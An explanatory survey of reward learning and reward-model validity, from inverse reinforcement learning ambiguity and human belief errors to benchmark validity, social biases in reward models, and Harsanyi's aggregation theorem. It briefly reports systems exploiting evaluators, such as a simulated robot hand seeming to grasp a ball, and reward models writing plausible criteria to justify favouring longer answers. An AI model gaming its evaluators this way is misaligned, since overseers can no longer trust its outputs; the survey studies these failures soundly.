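Developers often want to infer a reward function in one setting and use it in another, such as inferring it in a simulation and using it in the real world. An ambiguity that was harmless in the first setting may be serious in the second. Suppose the courier can instead take a safe road with a reward of −0.5. With a 10% chance of a spill, the shortcut is better under both sets of rewards, since it averages 0 under each. If ice raises the chance to 11%, the shortcut averages −1 for a courier who wants to arrive and 1 for one who wants to spill the meal. The safe road is now better for a courier who wants to arrive, but a machine that had inferred the wrong rewards would keep taking the shortcut.

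A change in the discount can do the same. Under the original rewards, raising γ from ½ to 1 makes the kitchen route even better, with a return of 8 against 3 for delivering the meal cold. Under the reshaped rewards, the returns are 0 and 1, so the machine delivers the meal cold. With larger potentials, a much smaller change in γ is enough. If the kitchen's potential is 200, the rewards become 98 for going to the kitchen and −192 for delivering the hot meal. These rewards fit the courier's behaviour perfectly when γ is 0.5, but delivering the meal cold has the higher return when γ is 0.51.

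Skalse and Abate prove that this is a general problem. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, and this distance limits how much we can lose by optimising one instead of the other. If the dynamics or the discount change at all, two reward functions that fit the old behaviour equally well can be at a distance of 1 in the new setting. The only exception is that changing the discount makes no difference in an environment where actions don't affect what happens next.

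These results describe the worst case. They show that bad reward functions fit the data, but not that an algorithm would choose one. An algorithm that prefers small rewards, for example, would avoid 98 and −192. The result about dynamics also depends on rewards that vary with an action's outcome, but these would be hard to rule out because the reward function has to rate spilling a meal as worse than delivering it.

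We can reduce the ambiguity by watching the same person in several environments. If we learn that the shortcut is worth 0 when the chance of a spill is 10% and −10 when it is 20%, we have two equations, and only rewards of 10 for arriving and −90 for spilling satisfy both. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing environments so that fewer demonstrations are needed. The method first cycles through all the available environments and then picks those that most reduce uncertainty about the reward. In the paper's experiments, it needed significantly fewer demonstrations to learn a reward function that transferred.

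### Values and mistakes

So far we have assumed that we know how people turn their values into actions. The courier who stops at the kitchen might plan well and want to deliver hot meals, or they might want to deliver cold meals but plan so badly that they always pick the wrong route. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls the link between a person's reward function and their behaviour a *planner*, and asks whether we can infer the planner and the reward function at the same time.

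"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof is trivial, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. Observing behaviour in new environments doesn't help, since a courier who always does the opposite of what they want will act exactly like a courier who wants the opposite and pursues it. Whatever a machine does, some compatible reward function makes its loss, meaning its shortfall from the best achievable reward, at least half of the largest loss possible.

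Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Adding a few symbols to a program for someone who is bad at pursuing a goal turns it into a program for someone who is equally bad at avoiding the opposite goal. An even simpler explanation is that people want to do exactly what they do, with a reward of 1 for each action they take and 0 for any other. A realistic account is longer because it has to describe human biases. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the rest, since program length depends on the programming language, and nobody has a precise definition of a reasonable language.

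Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observation alone isn't enough to learn what people value, and that we also need assumptions about their values or how they plan. They also note that people often agree on when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that people share such assumptions. The argument against learning values from behaviour alone is convincing, but few researchers attempt that. Assuming that people usually try to get what they want is reasonable, and it rules out the perverse courier. It is harder to say how accurate the rest of the model has to be.

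### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate studied which errors in a model of human behaviour are harmless when we use it to infer rewards. If we assume Boltzmann-rational behaviour but misjudge how noisy people are, we only multiply the inferred rewards by a constant. This is the only harmless error if we need the correct ranking of all policies. If we need only the best policy, the Boltzmann-rational model still works as long as people take every action sometimes and the best action most often. If we assume optimal behaviour instead, no error is harmless.

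Errors about the discount or the dynamics can be much worse. Even arbitrarily small ones can put the inferred reward function at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one, because reward functions that are equivalent under one discount can be very different under another. Skalse and Abate find this surprising, since researchers usually choose the discount somewhat arbitrarily. They also prove that a tiny error in the observed behaviour can have a large effect, but their proof concerns people who barely care what happens and so choose almost at random. A small change in these people's choices can reverse the inferred reward.

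Psychologists find that *hyperbolic* discounting, which divides a reward t steps away by 1 + kt, fits people better than multiplying by γ at each step. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym membership, with k = 1. The rewards are −1 for buying the membership, −16 for exercising, 30 for the benefits of exercise, and 0 for going home. Before the purchase, the plan to buy and then exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home.

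An observer who assumed ordinary discounting would conclude that this person likes paying for gym memberships, or likes going home while having one. Knowing how the person discounts doesn't fully solve the problem. The 2025 paper proves that, with any discounting other than the ordinary kind, behaviour generally contains too little information to identify the correct optimal policy. The correct policy is also unclear, since the person wanted to exercise when they bought the membership but wanted to go home when they reached the gym.

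Like noise, irrationality can be informative if we model it correctly. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes earlier work in which modelling people's systematic errors led to better inferences than if the people had been perfectly rational. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that most such models treat a person's way of choosing as fixed, although people learn as they go.

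### Separating goals from beliefs

A person can also act on false beliefs. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes someone who wants a robot to reach a treasure on a grid quickly and compares two short clips of its movements. In clip A, the robot loses one point and ends at the left edge. In clip B, it loses two points but moves nearer to the treasure. Most people would choose B, but someone who mistakenly believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, near the treasure, would choose A.

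An algorithm that counts only the rewards within each clip can't explain a preference for B, which costs more. Another approach scores each action by how close it comes to the best available one, and assumes that the person understands the environment. If the person wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, this algorithm infers a large reward at the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip as

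r₀ + r₁ + … + V(final state)

where V is what the person expects to gain after the clip ends. The false belief then raises V at the left edge and leaves the rewards alone. The algorithm can separate the two because clips that end in the same state have the same V, so any preference between them must come from the rewards.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that the rewards inferred in this way represent the person's real preferences under two main conditions. First, some reward function must represent those preferences. Second, the person must judge every clip by imagining its future in the same way. The imagined future can be wrong, but where the clip ends must not affect it in the long run.

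*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) considers false beliefs about what an AI system has done. In an early experiment, people watching videos of a simulated robot hand sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, so their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour. If we know what they believed, we can conclude that they approve of grasping the ball.

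In Lang and Forré's model, people judge behaviour by its features. A behaviour's value is the sum of its features' strengths, each multiplied by the reward for that feature. For example, a child called Alice rates four stories.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
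| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Subtracting twice story 2's rating from story 4's gives a reward of 2 for non-linear storytelling. Moral lessons must then have a reward of −1, rule-breaking −2 and scariness 1. Four ratings are enough to predict what Alice would think of any other story, as long as these are the only features she cares about.

A person's ratings depend on the features they believe are present, which may differ from the real ones. A change to the rewards is undetectable if it leaves all the person's ratings the same. Lang and Forré define the remaining ambiguity as the effect of undetectable changes on the value of the system's actual behaviour. This ambiguity disappears if we can write the true features of every possible behaviour as a weighted sum of the feature lists the person believed they saw. Prior knowledge can also remove it. If we knew that Alice's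 rewards for scariness and moral lessons were equal and opposite, we wouldn't need story 3.

Suppose a reviewer rates four pieces of code and misses the only security flaw in them. No rating depends on security flaws, so a reward function that encourages them fits the feedback as well as one that punishes them. If the reviewer also rates a fifth piece of code and notices a security flaw in it, that rating removes the ambiguity. The missed flaw then does no harm, provided we know that the reviewer missed it.

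Lang and Forré accept that we can't know people's beliefs exactly. They prove that a broader model of those beliefs can replace the true one if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model can, and if it leaves no ambiguity about people's values. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model, but they haven't tested this. Feedback alone can't establish whether a model of a reviewer's beliefs is right, because a code reviewer who misses a security flaw would give the same rating as one who sees it and doesn't mind.

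## Do reward models record value or something correlated with it?

We also can't tell from feedback alone whether a finished reward model measures value or something that usually goes with it, such as length or a cheerful tone. Psychologists face the same problem with *constructs*, their term for attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence and extraversion. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines *construct validity* for language model tests as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about what the test is meant to measure.

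### How psychologists test validity

The usual tests compare an instrument with other instruments and with later events.

- *Convergent validity.* Different instruments for the same construct should agree.
- *Discriminant validity.* An instrument should agree less with instruments for other constructs.
- *Predictive validity.* Scores should predict outcomes that depend on the construct.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the first two tests to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl and calls them the core of the original idea of construct validity. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed running both tests at once by measuring several constructs with several methods and comparing all the correlations. *AI Assisted Economics Measurement From Survey* (2026) still bases its checks on this method.

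Suppose people rate some answers for accuracy and politeness, and two reward models score the same answers, one for each quality. The reward model's accuracy scores have a correlation of 0.4 with people's accuracy ratings, but 0.9 with the other model's politeness scores. We should then doubt that the "accuracy" model measures accuracy, because its scores are closer to the politeness scores than to people's ratings of accuracy. A word counter would have a similar problem, since its counts might correlate fairly well with human preferences but would correlate much more strongly with other measures of length.

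Few researchers run such tests on AI systems. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models, and only 53% presented any evidence of construct validity. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks often had contested definitions for targets such as "harmlessness".

### Accuracy on current benchmarks

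Researchers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it gives the highest score to the response labelled as best. This is a convergent test because it checks whether the model's scores agree with another measure, the labels.

Reward models' accuracy varies widely between benchmarks. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) lists a score of 95% for one leading model on RewardBench, a standard set of 2,985 pairs. RewardBench 2 is harder. It has 1,865 cases, most of which ask for the best of four responses, so guessing would get 25% on those (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026). *BiArbiter* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, scored 76.5% overall on RewardBench 2 but only 41.9% on whether responses follow precise instructions. A new 4-billion-parameter scorer reached 44.4% on that part. When the right answer depends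 on an individual's tastes, no model exceeds 76% in any domain (*Personalized RewardBench*, 2026).

A benchmark's pairs of responses may also differ from those users see. *DualEval* (2026) checked two reward models against the choices of people comparing chatbots. The public model predicted the winner in 57% of coding comparisons and 71% of mathematical ones. The proprietary model did better in every domain, predicting 72% to 88% of winners. Checking against people's choices is closer to a test of predictive validity, although a choice between two programs doesn't show whether the chosen one works.

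Reward models can rank very differently on two benchmarks meant to measure the same ability. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model notices subtle differences in content when length, formatting and style might mislead it (*Diffusion Reward Models*, 2026). *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 models on both RewardBench and RM-Bench. SteerLM-RM-70B came second on RewardBench with 88.8% and last on RM-Bench with 52.5%, barely better than guessing. Its high RewardBench score is therefore weak evidence that it can tell content from style.

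Chen and colleagues also point out that a reward model can make the right choice for the wrong reason. Some reward models write out their criteria before choosing. If training rewards only the final choice, such a model can pick the longer response and write plausible criteria to justify it. To discourage this, Chen and colleagues rewarded the model only when its choice was right and the differences it listed matched reference evidence. Their larger model ranked first on RM-Bench with 76.1%, but it scored 86.1% on RewardBench, below several models without this training.

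### How disagreement limits the test

Human labellers often disagree. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. They agreed more about law and science than about the arts and daily life. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), annotators with PhD-level training agreed 63% of the time before discussion and about 85% after it.

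The paper on research reports treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model trained on its labels, and regards its own model's 65.7% as close to the limit. This bound is too low. Suppose that one response in each pair really is better, and that each expert independently picks it with probability q. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement rate of 71.4% between experts gives a q of about 0.83, so a perfect reward model would match a single expert about 83% of the time and the majority of three experts about 92% of the time. The model would match an expert more often than two experts match each other because only the expert would make mistakes.

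Noisy labels also make good models look more alike. A model that picks the better response 90% of the time would match a single expert in about 76% of cases (0.9 × 0.83 + 0.1 × 0.17), while a perfect model would match in 83%. The true gap of 10 points shrinks to 7, which a small test may miss. Noise also makes very high scores suspect. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' judgements, finds that a single rater matches the verdict of a five-person panel 74% of the time on average. According to the paper, any model that scores above 78% on this data has probably seen the test answers or been tested on faulty labels.

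All this assumes that each pair has a right answer. If the experts disagree because they value different things, the test only measures how well a model predicts that panel's judgments. The rise from 63% to 85% after discussion suggests that many disagreements were oversights, although some annotators may have deferred to confident colleagues.

High agreement among labellers doesn't show that their labels measure value. If every labeller overrates confident prose, they will agree with each other, and a reward model that also overrates it will score perfectly against their labels.

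### What else earns a high score

To find out which features a reward model pays for, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, studied a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project and 160,800 pairs of dialogues from a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 Turbo marked each dialogue for 19 features. Two were targets, helpfulness and harmlessness. The others, such as eloquence and positive tone, were features the model might pick up by accident. Revel and colleagues then fitted the equation

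reward = baseline for the prompt + sum of (β × feature) + error

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and its β is the number of points it adds when the other features stay the same. Before training on this dataset, harmlessness lowered the reward by 0.85 points, and afterwards it raised the reward by 2.09. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 points to 0.81. Training thus moved the rewards in the intended direction without removing the bonus for style. That bonus is not necessarily a fault, since eloquence can make an answer better.

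In a cleaner test, another language model changed the style of a random 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. The share of pairs in which the human-preferred text scored higher fell from 74% to 71%. The odds of a new error rose by about 13% when the preferred text became less positive in tone, and by about 12% when the rejected text became more positive. These effects are small, but changing the tone without changing the content shouldn't often reverse a judgement about helpfulness or harm.

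Even before the rewriting, the reward model contradicted the human label in 26% of pairs. Some of those labels may have been wrong. GPT-4 Turbo rated the two texts equal on the target features in 73% of pairs. When it favoured one text, it agreed with 86% of the human labels that the reward model matched both before and after training, but with only 34% of those the reward model never matched. Revel and colleagues conclude that ambiguous pairs cause part of the disagreement. The agreement between the two models could also come from a shared bias.

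Evidence suggests that language models share errors. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) compares reward models with older metrics for grading machine translations and summaries. In one test, language models judged whether a source article supported a summary. None matched the human labels more than about 74% of the time, and human raters matched each other 73% of the time, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched each other 89% of the time. If we allow for noisy labels in the same simple way as before, two models with independent errors would agree about 75% of the time. The 89% agreement suggests that the two models rely on similar features of the text, as Gehrmann also concludes.

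A metric trained specifically for the summary task correlated more closely with the human labels (0.59) than the language models did (0.42 to 0.50). On difficult translations from English into Chinese, a small metric from 2022 picked the better version 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. From Chinese into English, GPT-4o did so 77% of the time and the small metric 59%. A general judge of quality can therefore miss things that a specialised metric detects, and vice versa.

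Rewards for a single, fairly clear quality can fail the convergent test too. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) scored the output of several methods that use rewards to make language models more factual, applying every method's reward to every method's output. The rewards disagreed with each other and with the factuality benchmarks because they favored length, format or brevity. One reward rose with the number of filler claims in a response. Another gave higher scores to the original model's text than to text from the model trained with that reward.

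Small design choices also change what a score tracks. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained two types of reward model from the same language models, with the same data and loss. One type had the usual extra layer that outputs a score. The other calculated the score from the probabilities the language model gives to the words of a response. The second type was usually less accurate on paraphrased or translated test responses, because it relied more on the particular words, but it did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

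### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Benchmarks test reward models only on the pairs of responses that someone thought to include. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* avoids this limit by scoring every token in a model's vocabulary, up to about 256,000, as an answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. The highest-scoring token was "LOVE" for one model and "freedom" for another from the same developer.

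A more serious problem appeared among the lowest scores. Words for Black people and gay people ranked near the bottom, in one model close to words for killers and massacres. In a search over longer answers, "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring responses both to a question about the greatest thing and to one about the worst. This suggests that the model penalises any mention of the group, whatever the answer says about it. The researchers suspect that such words appear unusually often in the unsafe or rejected examples used for training. They report no bias in favour of any group.

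The researchers also compared the scores with EloEverything, a website where about 12,500 users had made 1.8 million choices between people, things and ideas. Out of more than 7,000 items, "Black people" ranked about 200th for the users and about 6,600th on average for the models. On average, a model and the users put about 65% of pairs in the same order (a rank correlation of 0.29), while two models agreed on about 78% (0.55). The models therefore share something that the users' choices do not explain.

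Word frequency is one correlate that reward models may be recording. More common words tended to score higher. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, this association remained statistically significant in two to eight of the ten models, depending on the question. A word's frequency in English has no obvious bearing on whether it names the greatest thing ever.

The comparison with people is rough. The website's users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures and answered a slightly different question. One-word answers are unlike the long responses that reward models usually score. These differences could explain some of the low correlation with the users, but they don't explain why reward models would score a group's name as a bad answer to opposite questions.

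### Values inherited from the base model

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined whether the values of a reward model's base model, the language model that developers adapt to make it, carry over into its scores. They studied ten leading reward models based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, using 54 versions of the question about the greatest or worst thing. They sorted words using a list compiled by psychologists for two broad kinds of value: *agency*, which covers individual achievement ("success", "skills"), and *communion*, which covers relationships ("love", "friends").

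When scoring words for the greatest thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. On average, the ten highest-scoring words included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models. The original Llama and Gemma models differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words, before they were turned into reward models.

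Published reward models differ in many ways, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same preference data and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, levelled off about a third of the way through, and never closed. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mitigate the difference. Reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. A published pair of Llama and Gemma reward models kept a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its values too.

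This experiment is the clearest evidence against validity. Both models learned from the same human judgements, so those judgements cannot explain the gap between their scores. Under Borsboom's definition, variations in value should cause the variations in scores, but here the choice of base model caused them. The result doesn't show that either model is wrong about love and freedom. Annotators may never have made comparisons that bear on the question, in which case the scores reflect what the network learned from ordinary text and don't measure anyone's preference.

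### When two tests of the same bias disagree

Developers need tests to detect any biases in reward models, and they need to validate those tests. Ghazaryan and Dönmez ran two tests of gender bias on 27 models, including 16 dedicated reward models. WinoGender changes only the pronoun in a sentence about someone's job. StereoSet offers two continuations of a text, one that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it.

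ArmoRM, a widely used reward model, was almost perfectly neutral on WinoGender. On StereoSet it scored the gender stereotype higher about two thirds of the time, the highest rate among the five models Ghazaryan and Dönmez examined in detail. Across the 16 reward models, the size of the bias on one test correlated only weakly with its size on the other (0.38, which could be chance). The tests may be measuring different things, since a model can be neutral between "he" and "she" and still score a stereotyped description higher. If so, a neutral result on one test isn't enough to call a model free of gender bias.

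A model's rank on RewardBench had almost no correlation (−0.09) with the size of its gender bias on WinoGender. Overall bias scores can also mislead. One model looked nearly neutral on StereoSet overall because its preference for stereotypes about gender and professions cancelled out its avoidance of those about race and religion.

The wording of the prompt can matter even more. In a test of everyday moral judgement, one large reward model picked the acceptable action 39% of the time when the prompt was a fixed, general question, and 99.6% of the time when it asked for what the test measured. Anyone who ran only the first version would have concluded that the model had no grasp of common-sense morality.

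### Would the scores survive a change of instrument?

We can estimate how much a measurement depends on the instrument by measuring the same things in several ways. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) did this for the preferences that language models express about their own treatment, rather than for reward models. Hung used five question formats to ask eight models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing their memory between conversations, and excluded three models that gave too many unusable answers. Among the remaining five, 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's depended on the format, and 12.4% held across formats. In simulated data with no format effect, the format-dependent share was below 36.5% in 95% of cases.

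The models' rankings of the outcomes had a reliability of 0.35, where 1 means perfectly repeatable. Hung projects that reaching 0.8 would take about 38 formats, and that repeating the same questions more times would hardly help. The study is small, with five usable models and answers collected in under two hours, and it involves no human judgements. It is only an analogy for reward models, but its design would be well suited to studying them.

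Researchers could have the same people judge the same responses by choosing, rating, stating a price and accepting gambles. They would fit a separate reward model to each kind of judgement, starting from the same base model, and use all of them to score a new set of responses. They could then calculate how much of the variation in scores between responses is shared across the reward models. The more is shared, the more the scores reflect the responses and the people judging them, rather than the way the researchers asked. Changing only the numbers printed on a rating scale can change the ratings, which gives some reason for concern. PRISM-X gives more encouraging evidence for two of these methods, because average ratings and average bids for its four models moved closely together.

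### Can better data remove these faults?

Defenders of reward models can reply that these faults belong to particular models and that better data will remove them. The best evidence for this comes from RM-Bench results, which *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces for two generations of Skywork reward models based on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The earlier one scored 64.7% overall and 49.3% on the hardest pairs, no better than guessing. A later one, trained on a set of 40 million comparisons, scored 96.0% and 93.5%. Reward models can therefore be less easily misled by style than most have been.

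Ordinary carelessness by labellers is also a manageable problem. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, replacing half of the training labels with random ones lowered RewardBench accuracy only from 84.3% to 75.7%. But random mistakes in the test labels still make the results less precise.

The defence partly answers the findings about social bias and inherited values. In Ghazaryan and Dönmez's study, the seven reward models ranked highest on RewardBench were the only ones that clearly avoided racial stereotypes, so this bias is not inevitable. If harmful examples caused the low scores for identity groups, adding harmless examples that mention those groups should help. More comparisons also narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma. But developers can correct a bias only after someone has looked for it, and most of those seven models still favoured gender stereotypes. The Qwen results also suggest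 that more data of the same kind will not always override the base model.

More data doesn't correct errors that all labellers share, such as overrating confident prose. And when two ways of asking for judgments disagree, collecting more answers to one of them doesn't show which is right. Both problems call for evidence from outside the labels. Developers can run a program to see whether it works, and a clinic can follow up with patients to see whether advice helped them. It is much less clear what the evidence would be for a letter of condolence or a summary of a political dispute.

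## Does a scale of preference or pleasure measure what is good?

Suppose developers had solved every problem described so far and knew a person's utility function exactly. Three outcomes have utilities of 0, 25 and 100. These numbers mean that the person would swap the middle outcome for a gamble between the best and the worst if the chance of the best were above 25%. They don't show whether moving from the middle outcome to the best would improve the person's life three times as much as moving from the worst to the middle. If it would, the utilities measure differences in *well-being*, which is how well a life goes for the person living it. Otherwise, a machine that maximises them may be maximising something other than well-being.

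### Harsanyi's theorem

Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham held that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. Greaves (2017) points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that they gave almost no reason for adding people's well-being instead of combining it in some other way. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave a reason with his *aggregation theorem*, which has three conditions.

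- What is better or worse for each person obeys the expected-utility axioms, so each person has a utility function.
- What is better or worse overall obeys the same axioms.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that

overall value = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

where u₁ to uₙ are the people's utilities and the weights a₁ to aₙ are positive.

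The proof starts from the third condition. Two lotteries that give everyone the same expected utility are equally good overall, so overall value depends only on people's expected utilities. If we mix two lotteries half and half, each person's expected utility and the overall value are both halfway between their values for the two lotteries. The same holds for mixtures in any other proportion. Overall value must therefore be a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, plus a constant that we can ignore.

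Harsanyi wrote about what people prefer, while Greaves writes about what is better for them. The two versions are equivalent if satisfying people's preferences is what makes their lives go well. The weights raise the separate problem of comparing different people's units, so we will assume that every weight is 1.

### The square-root objection

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, and Harsanyi had only shown how to add up utilities.

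Taking the square root of a utility function keeps outcomes in the same order. Utilities of 0, 25 and 100 become 0, 5 and 10. The upper gap was three times the lower one, and now the two are equal. We can't tell from choices between gambles which set of numbers measures well-being, because both can predict the same choices. The rule for the square roots is just less neat, since we have to square them before averaging.

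Suppose Maya and Tom have these utilities for two outcomes.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's utility | 81 | 36 |
| Tom's utility | 1 | 36 |
| Total utility | 82 | 72 |
| Maya's square root | 9 | 6 |
| Tom's square root | 1 | 6 |
| Total of the square roots | 10 | 12 |

Harsanyi's theorem ranks X above Y. If well-being is equal to utility, X also has more total well-being, so a utilitarian would agree. If well-being is the square root of utility, Y has more total well-being, but the theorem still ranks X first because the ranking now adds the squares of people's well-being, which favours outcomes where one person does extremely well. If well-being is the square of utility, the same ranking gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off, a view called prioritarianism. The theorem therefore seems compatible with several conflicting ethical theories.

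Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer by imagining a utilitarian observer who already has a measure of each person's well-being that doesn't come from gambles, and who ranks outcomes that involve no risk by total well-being. They prove, with some technical assumptions, that if the observer can extend this ranking to lotteries while meeting Harsanyi's conditions, the measure of well-being must be a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, apart from its zero and unit.

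In the table, Harsanyi's conditions require the observer to rank outcomes by adding utilities, which puts X first. If well-being is the square root of utility, utilitarianism requires the observer to add the square roots instead, which puts Y first. Different weights could remove this conflict but would create others. A utilitarian who accepts Harsanyi's conditions must therefore reject the square root as a measure of well-being. But someone who is sure that the square root is the right measure can reject utilitarianism instead. Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge that they are answering Sen's criticism, not proving utilitarianism.

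### Did well-being have a scale of its own?

The objection assumes that well-being is already a definite quantity, which utility may or may not match. The philosopher John Broome doubts that assumption. Greaves quotes him as saying that we have concepts of better and worse, but probably no clear intuitive concept of how much better one thing is than another.

Greaves develops this reply with an example about moving cubic packages. Someone asks whether a package twice as big as another needs a doorway twice as wide. If "twice as big" means twice the side length, it does. If it means twice the volume, the doorway needs to be only 1.26 times as wide. Everyone knows which of two cubes is bigger, but ordinary usage doesn't settle what "twice as big" means, so the question has no answer until someone chooses a meaning.

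According to Greaves, the use of "well-being" before decision theory probably did not single out one precise scale. People agreed on some rough comparisons of how much something benefits a person, such as that $100 helps them more when they can barely afford food than when they are comfortable. Harsanyi chose a scale consistent with what people already meant, much as physicists had to choose between two meanings of "mass" after Einstein. On this view, Sen's question of whether utility is really well-being is about what the word "well-being" means.

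Greaves also gives a reason to choose utility over an arbitrary transformation of it. Utility, unlike the transformation, comes from judgements about which risks are worth taking, so it reflects how much is at stake for a person. Greaves presents the historical claim tentatively, because it depends on an unfinished theory of how words get their meanings.

If Greaves is right, there is no hidden scale that utilities could fail to match, so the relative sizes of the steps between outcomes would be correct by definition. But that wouldn't make someone's preferences a correct guide to what is better for them. If a person wants to eat a pie and doesn't know that they are allergic to it, a perfect record of their preferences gives the pie too high a score. A reward model would also still have to estimate the odds at which gambles break even, and it could get these wrong.

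Greaves's reply also shows that the practical disagreement is about Harsanyi's conditions. Those conditions rank X first among the options in the table, whatever we call well-being. Anyone who chooses Y because its total of square roots is higher has to reject one of them. Some philosophers reject the third because they value equality. Suppose one lottery gives 10 to either Maya or Tom and nothing to the other, with equal chances. A second gives both 10 or both nothing, also with equal chances. The two lotteries are equally good for Maya and equally good for Tom, so the third condition makes them equally good overall. Someone who values equality may still prefer the second, because it never leaves one person worse off than the other.

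### Measuring pleasure with a clock

Sen thought that we can judge the size of differences in well-being by introspection, without considering gambles. If so, the most obvious candidate for what we are judging is pleasure. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth described a *hedonimeter*, an imaginary instrument that records the intensity of a person's pleasure from moment to moment. The total pleasure in an episode is the area under the resulting curve, with pain counted as negative.

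A hedonimeter, an instrument for measuring pleasure, would need a scale. A reviewer complained in 1871 that it was meaningless to say that a steak and a beer give pleasure in a ratio of five to four. *Measuring the hedonimeter* (Skyrms and Narens, 2019) gives such statements a meaning by using time where von Neumann and Morgenstern used chance, drawing on earlier work by Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin. An hour spent two thirds at intensity A and one third at intensity B replaces a lottery with a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of B.

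- *Ordering.* The person can rank any two episodes, and the ranking has no cycles.
- *Independence.* If an hour at A is better than an hour at B, then half an hour at A and half an hour at C is better than half an hour at B and half an hour at C. The same holds for other divisions of the hour.
- *Continuity.* If A is better than B, and B is better than C, some division of an hour between A and C is exactly as good as an hour at B.
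- *Order doesn't matter.* Rearranging the parts of an episode leaves its value the same.
- *Joining.* Two episodes can follow one another to make a longer one, whose value is the sum of theirs. An episode that lasts no time has a value of zero.

Suppose we want to measure a person's pleasure in a warm bath, in reading and in standing in a queue. An hour of reading is exactly as good for them as 40 minutes in the bath and 20 minutes in the queue, so reading is two thirds of the way from the queue to the bath. If we give the queue 0 and the bath 30, reading gets 20. This is only an interval scale, since 100 for the queue, 130 for the bath and 120 for reading would fit equally well.

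We now let the length of the episode vary. The person judges that an hour in the bath followed by two hours in the queue is exactly as good as no episode at all. So the bath's value plus twice the queue's value must be zero, and the bath must still be 30 above the queue. The only solution is 20 for the bath and −10 for the queue, which puts reading at 10. Only the unit is still arbitrary, so this is a ratio scale. We can test the scale by checking whether the person judges an hour in the bath to be exactly as good as two hours of reading, as they should if it is correct.

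The reviewer's sentence also becomes meaningful. If eating steak has an intensity of 5 and drinking beer has an intensity of 4, then four minutes of steak are worth five minutes of beer. Joining episodes adds their pleasure together, just as laying rods end to end adds their lengths.

A ratio scale for each person doesn't give different people a common unit, so we can't add up their pleasures, but Skyrms and Narens show that we can multiply them. Suppose Peter's values for two episodes are 5 and 4, and Paul's are 2 and 3. The products are 10 and 12, so the second episode ranks higher, and it still does if we multiply all of Peter's values by 100.

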